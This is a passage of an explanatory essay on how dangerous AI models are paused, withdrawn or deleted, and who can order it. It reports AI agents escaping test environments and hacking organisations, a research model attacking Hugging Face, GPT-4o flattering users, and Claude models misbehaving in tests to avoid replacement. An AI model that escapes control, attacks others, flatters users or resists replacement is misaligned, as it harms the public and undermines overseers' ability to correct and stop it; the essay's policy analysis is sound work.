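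Not every company thought a pause was necessary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summarises Anthropic's position: the most capable models would not require a pause if staff followed the report's safeguards. Anthropic's own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a similar incident at Meta, which blamed an outside testing company for setting up the test wrongly. Fixing the environment instead of pausing the model is a reasonable response to an escape if the environment was the whole problem. OpenAI tried this in early July, but the environment was only part of the problem.

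### A release that OpenAI cancelled

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. This is better evidence than the quarantine of a research model that OpenAI is willing to give something up, because Astra was a finished product that customers would have paid for.

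It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up. The version number suggests a revision of Astra rather than a new generation, so the company probably lost an improvement and kept its main product. Cancelling a release is also easier than withdrawing a model customers already use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, gave OpenAI credit for its restraint but did not see a lasting commitment to pausing. He pointed out that companies have had failed training runs before, and that Anthropic had to rewind part of the training of its Mythos model after a bad alignment mistake. In his view, being willing to stop when little is at stake is only the first step towards stopping when the losses would be large.

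### Withdrawing a product from its users

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after only 16 hours in 2016. The decision was easy because Tay posted its offensive messages in public, where anyone could see the problem, and it was an experiment that earned no money. Microsoft had more trouble keeping Tay off. It accidentally restarted the chatbot, which flooded its followers with the same message telling them to take a rest, and had to withdraw it again.

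OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, is a closer comparison because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described bad decisions or signs of mental illness. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

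The total of roughly four days is quick for a product of that size, but OpenAI had a warning before the release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway because its automatic tests looked good and users in trials seemed to like it. The company later wrote that this was the wrong call. It had no test for flattery at that stage, and it did not treat the testers' unease as a reason to stop.

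Going back was easy because the old version was available and worked. Many users had no acceptable substitute when OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many complained that within about a day the company promised to give paying customers the old model back. OpenAI hadn't removed GPT-4o as an emergency measure, so the case is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people attached to a dangerous model would lobby for its return, as Newman had expected business customers to do.

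The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for longer. It used export controls to do this on 12 June 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days later.

| System | Time from first warning to stop | Who decided | What the owner gave up |
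|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Under 16 hours | Microsoft | An experiment |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 3 days from release to the start of the rollback | OpenAI | The newest version of a product, with the old one ready |
| Research model in the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Nearly 8 weeks | OpenAI | A research model |
| Research model that escaped in September 2026 | Under 3 hours | OpenAI | An unfinished model |
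| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Unclear | US government | Its best products, for 19 days |

Anthropic's case is the only one in the table where customers lost a company's best models and had no near-equivalent to fall back on, and that took a government order. We should be careful about drawing conclusions from so few cases. Some may also be missing, because a company that paused a leading model for an hour over a false alarm might never tell anyone.

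### Deleting a model for good

No AI company is publicly known to have deleted every copy of a leading model because it was dangerous. American regulators have ordered smaller companies to delete models, mostly for misusing people's data. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. The settlement required the company to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and any models or algorithms it had built with the improperly used data.

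Ordering Everalbum to delete its algorithms was a tougher penalty than it looked, because the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms built with wrongly obtained data. If Everalbum had only had to delete the photos, it would have kept the algorithms, which were the valuable part. But NBC News had exposed its use of customers' photos in May 2019, 20 months before the settlement. By the time of the settlement, the company had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and released a newer model that it said did not use those photos. Deleting the older algorithms therefore probably did the company little harm.

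A similar case involved Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020. The FTC's order of December 2023 banned the company from using such technology for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. This is the closer precedent for AI safety, because the FTC objected to the system's effects on people as well as to the handling of data. It also supports the case for separating suspension from destruction, because the harm ended when Rite Aid switched the system off, three years before the FTC ordered the deletion.

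It is difficult to check that no copy has survived a deletion. The FTC relies largely on sworn statements from the company, backed by penalties for lying. That may be enough for a photo company, but perhaps not when people think that what they have been told to destroy is precious. CIA staff, for example, kept shellfish toxin after Nixon's ban.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was safety. In some tests, Claude models that learned they would be replaced had misbehaved to avoid it, and a model may have less reason to resist shutdown if shutdown isn't permanent. Anthropic also wanted to keep old models for research, acknowledged that some users value them, and thought the models might have interests worth considering.

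The commitment fits with a quick pause, since a reversible order is easier to give. But the company would have to guard a dangerous model indefinitely, as scientists do with smallpox. Anthropic has since allowed for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete a model, and the promise does not seem to cover a short-lived experiment. Anthropic could therefore delete a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face if the company had barely used that model.

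### Who can order a withdrawal

The European Union has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

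The Commission may first hold talks with the company, and the procedure suits a dispute lasting weeks or months better than an emergency lasting hours. The power also concerns models on the market, and the law largely exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so the Commission probably could not have used the power to withdraw it. Withdrawal from Europe also would not require a company to delete anything or stop running the model elsewhere.

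On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy that day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority was not responding to a dangerous model, but the case shows how quickly a company can comply when an order is clear, temporary and limited to one country.

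The United States has no general law that lets an official order a dangerous model off the market. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of models before release and explicitly does not require licenses. Still, the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic that same month shows that the government can force a withdrawal. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that endangers Americans while running on an American company's own computers. The FTC can seek deletion, but only for unfair or deceptive conduct and usually after a long investigation.

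California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not let the state shut down a model.

If an American company's unreleased model begins to misbehave, the decision to stop it currently rests almost entirely with the company. Congress could change this by passing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three more proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.
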